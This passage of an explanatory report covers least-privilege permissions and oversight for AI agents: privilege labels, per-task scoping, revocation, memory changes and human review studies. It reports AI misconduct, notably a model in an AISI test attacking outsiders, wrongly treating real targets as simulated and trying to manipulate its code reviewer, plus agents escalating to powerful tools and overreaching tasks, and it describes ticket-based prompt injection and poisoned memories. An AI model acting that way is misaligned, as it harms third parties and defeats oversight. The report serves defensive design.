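| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
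| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| Irrelevant labels | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |

The labels alone halved the rate of premature escalation, a fall of 19.3 percentage points, but barely changed how often the model eventually used a powerful tool. In one scenario, the unaided model tried one lower-privilege tool, got an error and escalated. With labels alone, it tried all three lower-privilege tools, got three errors and then escalated to the same powerful tool. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, and the retry worked.

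Labels and instruction together increased safe completion on every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. Even in the best condition, five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of the tasks without using a powerful tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the five, but it rarely escalated. It usually tried each lower-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The study counts that as a failure to complete the task, but many companies would be happy with it.

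The irrelevant labels didn't reduce premature escalation on any model, so the improvement came from the information about privilege. When the researchers replaced 30% of the labels' values with random numbers in a smaller test, most of the benefit remained. This helps a company whose labels contain honest mistakes, but it also means agents may follow wrong labels. An outside tool server that writes its own labels could label a dangerous tool as low-privilege. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels can complement enforcement but can't replace it.

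A company that already has a permissions table could add the labels with little extra work, since the table records which operations each tool can perform. It should add the instruction too, because on most models the labels mainly delayed escalation.

### Permissions computed for each task

A company could also give the agent different permissions for each task, so that the powerful tools are available only when the task needs them. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this in September 2026 on 600 invented tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task came with the minimum set of permissions it required, out of 15 possible ones. The system works out the set in three steps:

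1. A **role ceiling** lists every permission that the department may ever use.
2. A **classifier**, a small language model trained for the purpose, reads the description of the task and estimates how likely it is that the task needs each permission. In the recommended setting, it grants a high-risk permission only if its confidence is at least 0.8. The threshold is 0.6 for medium risk and 0.4 for low risk.
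3. **Prohibitions** remove one permission from certain dangerous pairs, such as reading a database and making web requests, unless the company's policy lets that department combine them.

The agent receives only the permissions that remain after all three steps. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. An agent's exposure is the sum of the points for its permissions. Each permission is worth 3, 2 or 1 points according to its risk, and an agent with all 15 has 31 points.

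| Method | Exposure removed, compared with granting everything |
|---|---|
| Role ceiling alone | 27.9% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% |
| Role ceiling, classifier and prohibitions | 84.4% |

Computing permissions for each task removed about three times as much exposure as fixed roles. But 23% of the tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. The 84.4% figure counts those wrongly removed permissions as a success, so a system that granted no permissions would score 100%.

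Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for using the system in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, had to average at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. With each model at its standard thresholds, the trained classifier left 21% of tasks without a needed permission and gave 23% a permission they didn't need. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, left only 11% without a needed permission but gave 42% a permission they didn't need.

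A better classifier might not help much, because some of the permissions are too broad. Permission to read a database accounted for a quarter of all the unneeded grants, and it covers both harmless and sensitive tables. Noyan recommends splitting such permissions by how sensitive the data is. A cell in the permissions table that contains only "read" is too broad in the same way.

Adding the prohibitions to the classifier made no difference. When Noyan removed the classifier to simulate an attacker bypassing it, the prohibitions reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5–13.6% but also blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the prohibited pair and lost it because the role also included the other. Noyan therefore suggests checking prohibitions while the agent works, as the rule in *Bounded Agents* does.

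#### Ambiguous and manipulated descriptions

The study didn't measure how the classifier handles ambiguous tasks. The thresholds suggest that, when unsure, it would tend to grant low-risk permissions and withhold high-risk ones. If someone asked an agent to "sort out the problem with the Leeds order", the agent might get access to the company's internal notes but not to the customer database. It would then have to ask for more access or give up. That is a safe way to fail, but if it happens often, employees may learn to request every permission in their task descriptions.

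Manipulation of the task description is more dangerous. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much if an attacker can alter the description, but all 600 tasks were legitimate, so nobody knows how often this would happen. The role ceiling would still apply. In the example company, the danger is greatest for Coder, which takes its work from a ticket queue that strangers can write to. If the system used the ticket text as the task description, a stranger could influence Coder's permissions as well as its instructions. An employee should write the description, or at least approve it, before it goes to the classifier.

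Computed permissions would not have stopped the invoice agent either, because paying invoices and renewing the subscription use the same permission. The classifier shortens the list of operations but doesn't evaluate why the agent performs one of them.

### Fixed limits or judgement?

AISI concluded from its incident that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits. Its follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), supports this conclusion. The researchers recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. So an agent that gives the right answer about its limits may still not act on it. The researchers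 found similar results in models from other companies, and AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

AISI (2026) still investigates why models behave this way, but treats this as separate from building test environments that prevent harm whatever the models do. Noyan similarly argues for withholding credentials, because an agent, however clever, can't misuse one it doesn't have.

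The case for judgement is that a fixed list can't express purpose, as the possible limits on the invoice agent's payments show. Narrow limits can also leave an agent without a permission it needs, as happened in 23% of tasks. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson and colleagues add that an agent's needs can change during a task, when it discovers a new step.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about who enforces a limit and the second is about what a limit can express. If the invoice agent has to get the purchasing manager's approval for a new contract, the decision depends on the manager's judgement, not the agent's. Approval has its own weaknesses. Users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of its requests, and the agent in AISI's test tried to manipulate the person reviewing its code.

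The elastic least privilege proposal tries to use the agent's judgement without relying on it. The agent starts with few permissions and can temporarily acquire more, within a maximum that its owner sets. Each addition uses up part of a budget, and the agent can see the price before it chooses. The price rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. One such combination has three parts: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. If φ is the share of the combination that the agent has already held in the session or is requesting, the price is multiplied by:

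*s* = 1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 when an agent has one of the three parts and 3 when it has two. The system refuses the third part however much budget is left. A good planner would save its budget by choosing weaker tools. A compromised planner could use up the budget, but it could not exceed it or obtain all three parts. Nobody has yet tested whether this works in practice, and the results on privilege labels suggest that many agents would need an explicit instruction to save budget.

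People still disagree about how much to leave to the agent when an action is within every enforced limit and nobody reviews it. That should depend on the worst thing the agent could do in those cases. AISI could have prevented most of the attacks on outsiders by allowing downloads from a few listed sites and blocking everything else, which wouldn't have required software that understood what the agent was trying to do. The invoice agent could pay bills on its own when they match an open purchase order and send everything else to a person. It could also decide which of the matching bills to pay first, because a poor choice would cost the company little more than a late fee.

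## Changing permissions and keeping the table current

Deleting an entry from the permissions table doesn't remove the permission unless the systems that enforce permissions read their rules from the table. If they don't, somebody has to change the setting at the resource, check that the change worked, and then update the table. These steps apply, for example, to the possible leak of customer data from Reporting to Mailer.

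### One change from start to finish

The company can close the path from the customer database through the shared folder to external email by removing any one of the four entries on it. Reporting needs both of its entries to compile its figures, and Mailer's job is to send email, so the best one to remove is Mailer's read access to the shared folder.

The team then checks how Mailer uses that access. Suppose the file server's log for the past year shows that Mailer opened one file a week, always the delivery schedule. This matches the purpose in Mailer's entry, so the company can create a folder called Released and let Mailer read only that folder. The purchasing manager, who is responsible for Mailer, will read each schedule and copy it there.

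Before changing any settings, the team edits a copy of the table and traces customer data again, stopping wherever a person has to decide whether the data goes further:

| Customer data can reach, without a person's decision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Support, Reporting, Coder, Mailer | Support, Reporting, Coder |
| Resources | Ticket queue, shared folder, code repository, external email | Ticket queue, shared folder, code repository |

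The data can now reach three agents instead of four, and the unreviewed path to outside email is closed. The purchasing manager could still release a schedule that contains a customer's name, but she has only one short file a week to read. The change does not affect the other path, from Support through the ticket queue to Coder. For a longer policy, change-impact analysis could also list any requests that the edit affects by accident.

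It is safer for the administrator to set up Released, point Mailer and the mail server's attachment rule to it, and send one schedule successfully before removing Mailer's access to the shared folder. If the administrator removes that access first, suppliers may miss a week's schedule. Released should not be a subfolder of the shared folder, because it might inherit that folder's permissions. Reporting could then write to Released directly, which would reopen the path from Reporting to Mailer with no person on it.

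To verify the change, the team uses the agents' own accounts:

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Mailer reads a file in Released | Succeeds |
| Mailer reads a file in the shared folder | Fails |
| Reporting writes a file to Released | Fails |
| Mailer writes a file to Released | Fails |

The team should repeat the second test from any session that Mailer already had open, because some servers check permissions only when a session starts. It should also look for old files saved in Mailer's memory or working directory, since removing access to a folder doesn't delete copies.

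Finally, the team records who made the change and when, along with the test results and the reason, which is that Reporting could pass customer data to suppliers through the shared folder. If the reason isn't recorded, an administrator who finds the manual copying tedious might restore the old access next year. The team must also update Mailer's entry for sending email, because its purpose and attachment limit refer to the old folder.

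### Removing permissions that look unused

Most candidates for removal come from usage records. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), a study of 789 serverless applications (conventional programs that run on a cloud provider's machines), suggests how many unneeded permissions a company might find. Developers had granted the applications 538,390 permissions in total, but the study's analysis tool found that they required only 1,896. The average application had 683 permissions and the median had 9, so a minority of applications must account for most of the excess. Wildcards made the excess much worse, so they are a good place to start.

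Google Cloud automatically recommends which permissions its customers should remove. It suggests prioritizing service accounts and permissions that let an account increase its own access or impersonate another account.

However, a permission that looks unused may still be necessary, like one that Reporting needs only for the annual accounts. Google Cloud's system never recommends removing a permission that the account has used in the last 90 days, and it tries to predict which others the account will need. Even so, Google Cloud doesn't guarantee that its recommendations will preserve all necessary access. If an agent uses a permission on one day a year, a review on a random date has about a three-in-four chance of finding no use in the previous 90 days. The risk is greater for recovery permissions, because a company may go years without needing them and then need them urgently.

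*Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) studied 4.7 million log events from people using AWS at a software company. The average user performed 66 different kinds of action in the first month and 168 over the full 16 months. These averages cover different groups of people, but a month's log clearly misses much of what people eventually do. The study left out automated accounts because they behaved so consistently that deriving policies from their logs was easy. AI agents choose their own steps, so their logs are probably less reliable guides to what they will do later than those of ordinary automated accounts.

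Usage records can be misleading in two other ways. If an account received a permission less than 90 days ago, Google Cloud looks only at usage since then, so a permission granted a week ago may look unused based on only a week of records. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, calling the function that tests whether an account has a permission also counts as using that permission. An auditor who runs such tests from an agent's account could therefore make its unused permissions look used.

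Suppose Reporting has permission to restore the shared folder from a backup and has never used it. The team can't tell from the log whether to remove the permission, so they should ask Reporting's owner. If the permission is necessary, the company can grant it on request, with a person's approval, instead of leaving it in force all year. Someone has to be available to approve the request during an emergency, and the company should rehearse the restoration to check whether the arrangement works.

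Google Cloud suggests that companies could apply most recommendations automatically but have a person review those that change many permissions or revoke certain roles. For agents, it seems sensible to have a person also review any recommendation that affects recovery permissions, even if it changes only a few.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

Suppose Mailer starts sending suppliers the wrong schedules, and the company wants it to stop immediately. Stopping Mailer and revoking its authority are separate operations, as OpenAI points out. A token that Mailer has passed to another service may still work after Mailer stops, and revoking the token doesn't halt work already underway.

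| Action | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting Mailer's row in the table | Nothing, unless systems read the table | Everything |
| Stopping Mailer's process | The current run | Emails in the mail server's queue, helper agents, unexpired tokens |
| Revoking Mailer's token | New requests with that token, at services that know about the revocation | Tokens derived from it, and work that a service has already accepted |
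| Deleting Mailer's account and its entries in every access list | New logins and the account's permissions | Accepted work, and tokens that services don't check against the account |

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls the last action deprovisioning. It warns that if an agent's sessions are only cut off, the agent may keep its registration and trusted relationships, which someone could use later. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that helper agents can keep running unnoticed after the agent that started them has stopped. Its remedies include passing the stop signal on to the helpers and checking authorization at every privileged action, instead of only at the start of a task.

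In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe how a task can still cause an action after an operator cancels it, gets a confirmation, revokes the token, and sees the process exit. The task had already placed a message in another service's queue, and a worker there acts on it. To prevent this, Zhu and Wang propose to stop issuing authority under the old grant, have every affected service refuse later actions that depend on it, and account for every message in transit. If any evidence is missing, their system reports the result as indeterminate. In a small set of simulated tests, late actions succeeded when the system only cancelled the task or only stopped issuing authority, but failed when the services also refused them.

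#### When a confirmation is wrong

Even the services' own confirmations may not be enough. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) set up eight gateways that checked tool calls against locally stored permissions. Two receivers forwarded revocations to four gateways each. The researchers blocked one receiver's link to its gateways and then revoked a permission. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the sender had no sign of a problem. Of the 225 calls in the test, 112 went to the four gateways that had not received the revocation. Those gateways allowed all 112, and each call changed a file or a database. When the link worked, none of the 225 calls succeeded.

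The researchers chose in advance which gateways to cut off, so the test doesn't measure how often revocation fails in practice. It does show that a receipt proves only that the revocation was delivered. Liu and colleagues would count a revocation as complete once every known gateway confirms enforcement and separate checks at the resources find no further changes during a set period. For Mailer, this means reading the confirmation and also watching the mail server for outgoing messages after the revocation.

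#### Shared agents

Withdrawing a delegation can also remove too much. Suppose Dana and Eli both delegate to Support, and Support delegates some of Dana's work to Helper. If Dana leaves the company, deleting everything downstream of her would disable Support for Eli too. *VERA* (2026) gives a rule for choosing which agents should lose their authority. Let *R*(*G*) be the agents that some chain of delegations reaches in the graph *G*, and let *e* be the withdrawn delegation. The agents to cut off are:

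*R*(*G*) \ *R*(*G* without *e*)

These are the agents that had a valid chain before the withdrawal and have none after it. Support still has a chain from Eli, so it keeps its authority. Helper loses its authority if it worked only on Dana's behalf.

The rule is incomplete if Support can finish Dana's old tasks using the authority it still has from Eli. Zhu and Wang would let a task continue only if the remaining authority is enough by itself. Eli isn't allowed to read payment records, so a task that needs them has to stop.

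### How a correct table becomes false

A table can be accurate on Monday and wrong on Friday without anybody editing an agent's permissions. OpenAI gives the example of a connector that can only read data until an update adds a function that writes. It advises companies to block new functions until the tool's owner has reviewed them. Other changes need different checks:

| Change | How the table becomes wrong | How to catch it |
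|---|---|---|
| A tool gains a function | A cell still lists "read", but the agent can now write | Compare the tool's functions with the approved version |
| An owner leaves | Nobody can confirm that the purpose still holds | Look up the person's agents when they hand in their notice |
| The agent's model or memory changes | The permissions are correct, but someone approved them for an agent that behaved differently | Record the approved model and review major changes |
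| Temporary access stays | The entry has expired, but the account still works | Have the resource enforce the expiry date |
| A new account appears | An agent has no row | Regularly compare the company's accounts with the table |

Permission prompts are another source of error, because a reply can create a standing rule that nobody enters in the table. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of recording who wrote each rule.

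New accounts can appear faster than people can review them. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) followed one organisation's automated accounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud. About 11,000 accounts had permissions at the start, and about 20,000 others appeared or became active again over roughly a year. A table that covered every account at the start would have covered only about a third of those seen by the end. Most of these accounts were probably not AI agents, and one organisation may not be typical.

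### Agents that change themselves

Some agents save lessons from their work and use them later. Suppose Coder reads a stranger's ticket that recommends skipping a slow security test, and saves that advice as a general rule. Coder's row in the table stays the same, but the stranger has now influenced work unrelated to the ticket, and every change Coder proposes from then on may be less safe.

Research has paid more attention to what agents remember than to what their memories should permit. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey from June, classified 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks:

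| Topic | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving stored information | 269 | 62% |
| Writing information to storage | 200 | 46% |
| Authority, meaning what permits stored information to influence an action | 72 | 17% |
| Rollback, meaning undoing changes and their consequences | 27 | 6% |

Most of the survey's searches targeted neglected topics such as authority and rollback, so the true shares may be even lower. The survey described revocation that must spread through several delegations as "largely unaddressed". Liu and colleagues, Zhu and Wang, and *VERA* have since addressed parts of the problem, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review from November, includes revocation among the main mechanisms for controlling delegation. However, these are proposals and laboratory tests, so a company can't assume that its own software includes them.

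Undoing a bad change takes more than deleting one memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that the repair should also cover any summaries, skills, permissions and stored plans that came from that memory. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent restored from an old copy may repeat a payment it has already made or regain a permission that someone has revoked. For example, if the company restored Mailer from a backup made before the Released folder existed, the file server should still refuse it access to the shared folder, but any old credentials in the backup might still work.

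#### A fixed ceiling

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose two separate limits for agents that change. The first is a ceiling *B*, the set of effects that the agent may ever have under a grant. At any time, the agent's active permissions are:

Active = Proposed ∩ *B*

The proposed set can grow or shrink as the work changes, but only a new grant from the user can change *B*. Good test results might justify activating more permissions below the ceiling, but not raising it, because the agent may have produced the results itself.

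The second limit is a list of changes that the grant survives. Zhang and Zhang sort the relevant changes into six overlapping classes:

- the model, instructions or memory
- tools and credentials
- delegation to other agents
- the phase of the task, such as moving from testing code to releasing it
- the sources that influence the agent, such as a web page saved as a rule
- the controls on the agent, such as its sandbox or approval policy

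Suppose Coder's ceiling is its current row, and its grant stays valid when it gains new memories but not when its model changes. If the company switches models, the grant is suspended until somebody renews it, even though Coder's permissions are the same as before. A permissions table could record this in one extra field that lists the changes that require renewal.

Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed its ceiling if a monitor outside its control checks every action and correctly identifies the action's effects, and if delegated permissions also stay below the ceiling. The ceiling doesn't guarantee that the agent does what people want. In the security-test example, Coder would still be proposing changes, which its ceiling allows. The paper reports no experiments, so nobody knows how often the second limit would interrupt harmless work. If it suspended Coder after every new memory,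 developers would probably renew the grant without reviewing it.

### Scheduled reviews and reviews after a change

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends reviewing high-risk agents more often than low-risk ones. Software continually checks for unused and excessive permissions, and the team deals with the findings every week. In less frequent formal reviews, people consider questions that software can't answer, such as whether upcoming work will need an unused permission. AWS warns against relying on annual reviews or reviews done only after an incident.

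OpenAI puts more emphasis on reviews triggered by events. It would review an agent when the agent gains new tools, data access, autonomy or an execution environment that could change its impact. This is much faster than waiting for a scheduled review every 90 days, which would leave a harmful change unexamined for 45 days on average and possibly the full 90.

However, a review after a change happens only if something reports the change. An alert on Mailer's own permissions wouldn't fire when an administrator adds one of Mailer's groups to another group, or when an outside company changes the code behind a tool but keeps the tool's name and description. Some problems involve no event. If suppliers gradually stop using the emailed schedule, for instance, no system will report that Mailer no longer serves its purpose.

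Companies therefore need both kinds of review. AWS's guidance combines them, since it also calls for immediate alerts when someone modifies an agent's permissions. The example company could reasonably review Mailer whenever its tools, model, groups or owner change, and every three months regardless. The scheduled review should start from the accounts and settings at the resources, not from the table.

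### Permissions that expire on their own

A company can avoid some of this work by issuing permissions only when an agent needs them. Mailer reads one file a week, so it could request a token that lets it read Released for ten minutes. The permission would then exist for about 0.1% of the week. An old token would be useless to anyone who stole it, and a forgotten token would do no lasting harm. Permissions derived from a task can be issued the same way and end when the task does.

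Expiry also limits the damage when revocation fails. Ding and colleagues describe a protocol in which a helper agent's authority expires within a fixed time unless the agent that started the helper keeps sending a signal. Another proposal limits the number of operations instead of the time, since a fast agent can do a lot in ten minutes. For Mailer, a token that allows a single read would be safer than one that allows unlimited reads for ten minutes. Neither limit cancels work that another service has already accepted.

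Short-lived permissions make the table harder to interpret. At most times, Mailer would have no access to Released, and an auditor who checked its account would find nothing. But if Mailer can get a token whenever it asks, an attacker who controls Mailer can get one too. Its access then depends on the rule for issuing tokens, so the cell should refer to that rule:

| Question about the rule | Example answer for Mailer |
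|---|---|
| Who can request the permission? | Only the "mailer-prod" account |
| What can the rule issue? | Permission to read one file in Released |
| When does it issue it? | Once a week, after the purchasing manager has released a schedule |
| How long does it last? | Ten minutes, with no renewal |
| Who can change the rule? | The head of security |

When tracing data through the table, the auditor should treat anything the rule could issue as a permission Mailer already has. Otherwise, the trace might miss a path from Released to external email because Mailer had no token that day.

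The auditor also needs the history of grants, including each request, its reason, the permission issued and the time it ended, because a check on a single day can miss permissions an account holds at other times. In one group of about 1,200 accounts that Parisel studied, 132 repeatedly moved through a cycle of permission sets in which at least one step had no direct reverse. An account in such a cycle might have only read access on the day of an audit but regularly become an owner, with full control. Parisel would rate its risk by the most powerful permissions in the cycle. An auditor can use the history to identify such accounts and ask about them. Some of the cycles may have been legitimate maintenance, and Parisel didn't check whether any of the accounts had caused a security incident.

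## How well people read and write permission rules

A permissions table protects a company only if people use it well. They have to find facts in it, such as whether Mailer can send external email. They also have to judge whether each entry is justified and write rules for requests nobody has made yet. A clear layout makes facts easier to find, but there is much less reason to think it helps people judge entries or write good rules.

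### Finding a fact in the table

Windows XP displayed file permissions as a list of rules for one user or group at a time. *Expandable Grids*, a project page from CERIAS, Purdue University's information security centre, gives an example that many people misread. A user called Wesley can change a file because he belongs to a group that has permission to, but the rules listed for Wesley himself suggest that he can read it but not change it. To work out what he can do, someone has to look up the group's rules too and know how Windows combines them with his.

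In *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies*, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2008) introduced a display that shows users the combined result of all the rules. People and groups are listed along the top, and files and folders down the side. Each cell is green if access is allowed, red if it is denied, and yellow if the group or folder contains a mixture, which the user can expand to see in detail.

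A study with 36 participants compared the grid with the Windows XP interface. Endert's lecture slides *Visualization* (2009) describe the participants as engineering undergraduates, apparently with no experience as system administrators. They did 20 tasks, which included looking up permissions, changing them, comparing groups and resolving conflicts between rules. Students who used the grid were significantly more accurate and significantly faster.

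This is good evidence for laying out permissions as a table, but software calculated the grid's cells from the rules in force. If someone fills in a table by hand and makes a mistake, a clear layout won't correct it. Even calculated cells cover only the file system's rules, so they would not show that Mailer can open a file containing someone else's password.

The students also looked at the permissions because the researchers asked them to. *Proximity Displays for Access Control*, a thesis, observes that ordinary users treat access control as a secondary task and rarely open a separate program to review it. An auditor will open the company's table as part of the job, but the purchasing manager, who is responsible for Mailer, may never open it. The thesis proposes showing permissions in small displays next to the data. The company could show Mailer's current permissions on the screen where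 the manager releases the weekly schedule.

### Seeing a problem and fixing it

A follow-up study, *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009), found that a clear display isn't enough if the rules behind it are confusing. In the study, 54 science, engineering and mathematics students used a simulated file server with about 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. Six of their tasks involved conflicting rules.

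In one case, a teaching assistant called Jana needed permission to edit a handout. One of her groups had permission, but another was denied it. Under the Windows rules, a group's denial overrides a personal permission for the same file, so when a student clicked on Jana's red square, it stayed red. The only solutions were to change the denied group's rule or remove Jana from that group, which could have side effects. The researchers' alternative gave priority to the more specific rule, so a personal permission for Jana would override her group's denial.

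Each combination of display and rules had 18 students. These are the shares of attempts that were correct:

| Tasks | Windows display, Windows rules | Grid, Windows rules | Grid, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks in which one of the two sets of rules gave the right result by default | 29% | 54% | 65% |
| Two tasks that required an exception to a group's denial | 42% | 17% | 81% |
| All six | 33% | 42% | 70% |

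The grid helped considerably in the first four tasks, even with the Windows rules. In the other two tasks, students who used the grid with the Windows rules did worse than those who used the ordinary Windows display. The groups were small, so some of that difference could be chance, but the grid clearly didn't help people make a change that the rules prevented.

Participants did worse with the new rules on another task, in which a teaching assistant called Kent had lost his job and was supposed to lose access to the grades. Under the new rules, his old personal permission overrode the denial that applied to students, and only half of the participants noticed and corrected this. With the grid and the Windows rules, 88% completed the task correctly.

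Reeder and colleagues consider this risk slight and worth taking in many applications, but it seems less acceptable for AI agents. If the company banned all agents from the payroll folder, an exception that somebody gave Reporting two years ago would still work. It is safer to let a denial override everything, as AWS's policy languages do, and to have a solver list the legitimate access that a new denial would block.

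### Judging whether an entry is justified

Anyone can see from the table that Mailer is allowed to send external email. To judge whether it should, a reviewer needs to know whether suppliers still use the schedule and whether there is a safer way to deliver it. Many companies periodically ask each agent's owner to confirm or remove each of its permissions, but owners may confirm them all without thinking.

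Careless reviewing is hard to detect from approval rates. Suppose a list has 200 entries, of which 10 are unjustified. A reviewer who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%, and one who rejects only the 10 unjustified entries has a rate of 95%. The careless reviewer is also right about 95% of the entries. Similarly, the 93% approval rate for one vendor's coding agent doesn't prove that its users were careless, because most of the requests may have been justified.

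A better test includes some requests that the reviewer should refuse, as in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). One group of 34 people approved or denied every action of a simulated assistant. They approved 94% of the actions that the assigned task required. They weren't approving blindly, but they still allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the task.

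Reviewing a permission is probably harder than reviewing an action. Yan's participants saw a plain description of one action, including the amount or recipient. Someone reviewing the permission "send external email" has to imagine every message that Mailer might send, but can take longer and consult other people. The lender's access review, for instance, correctly identified service accounts with permissions that no job justified.

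A company can test its reviewers by adding invented entries that grant no real access to the review list. If it adds 20 unjustified entries and a reviewer removes 12, that reviewer caught 60% of them. The company should also count the justified entries that the reviewer removes, since someone who removed everything would catch all 20.

### Surveys on reviews and audits

Surveys can show whether companies say they review permissions, but not whether the reviewers make good decisions. The recent ones also come from companies that sell products for the problems they describe:

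- Illumio, a security company, published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, as Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports. In October, Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported that 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.
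- Cequence, which sells protection for AI agents, had a research firm survey 202 IT and security leaders. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 94% were confident that their agents didn't have more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it.
- Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, found that 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review, according to Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*.

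All three are weak evidence because the respondents described their own organisations and a frightening result helps the sponsor sell its product. The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In the Illumio survey, the share of positive answers was 35 percentage points lower when the question was about auditing every action rather than general visibility. Some of the 49% might have said no if asked to reconstruct a particular agent's actions from last month.

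The Cequence result is also hard to interpret. SecureWorld describes a gap between what organisations believe and what they have verified, while the headline of Cequence's press release says only 33% "actually enforce it". Enforcing a limit is different from verifying it, since a company may have a read-only database account that nobody has tested, or may have tested an account and found that it can write.

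In the Illumio survey, respondents also named their two main controls for AI. Only about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, which made it the least popular answer. But because respondents could name only two controls, many of the others may also have lists of permissions. The surveys do suggest that being confident about an agent's permissions is a poor substitute for checking them, which is plausible even without precise figures.

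### Writing a rule that settles future cases

People can write rules in advance instead of approving each action. Yan tested whether this protects them better. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and other errands. None worked in the software industry. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

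Each participant used one of three systems:

- **Approval of each action:** the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** a language model allowed eight necessary actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules:** before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

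| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved was too uncertain to count as a benefit once the time spent writing the rules was counted.

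The comparison with automated review provides little evidence about whether a model can block overreach. The model could only allow an action or refer it to the participant, so people made every decision about overreach in that group too.

#### Most people chose "ask"

The 35 people with standing rules wrote 140 rules between them, and 114 of these were "ask". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. The rules affected the 245 attempts at overreach as follows:

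| Rule | Number written | Attempts at overreach covered | Attempts that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 114 | 199 | 133 |
| Allow | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Never | 16 | 31 | 0 |
| Total | 140 | 245 | 148 |

People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, or 90%. The "never" rules worked every time, but people wrote few of them, perhaps partly because the categories were too broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport lounge pass but also the airport ride that the user had requested. Broad categories don't explain why 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for private information, where every attempt was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing useful. But they couldn't have known that in advance, so choosing "ask" was reasonable.

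It is less clear why people who wrote standing rules then approved so much. They approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action and 46% in the group with automated review. For the request to read private messages, the rates were 74%, 35% and 43%. Some of this is a selection effect. People who chose "never" for private information didn't get those prompts, so more permissive people answered them. But selection can't explain why standing rules blocked less overreach overall, because that figure includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps having written a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't test this.

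The participants with standing rules didn't notice that they were less protected. They felt about as much in control as the others, so user satisfaction would have been a poor way to choose between the systems.

#### How far the result applies

The most important limitation is that the participants were not security staff. A security engineer who writes rules for Mailer knows about prompt injection, has more time than the 11 minutes a typical participant took, and can ask colleagues for advice. The percentages therefore don't predict how often a security team would approve overreach. They are more relevant to employees who supervise their own agents.

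There are other limitations:

- The day was simulated, so careless approvals cost the participants nothing.
- Overreach meant anything beyond the assigned task, which some people may have wanted anyway. In the group that approved each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Without that call, the approval rates would be 61% with standing rules and 32% with approval of each action, so the gap remains.
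- Yan assigned the last participants only to standing rules, to make the groups more equal in size. Among the 94 people from the initial random assignment, standing rules blocked 25 points less overreach than approval of each action, but only 16 of those people had standing rules.

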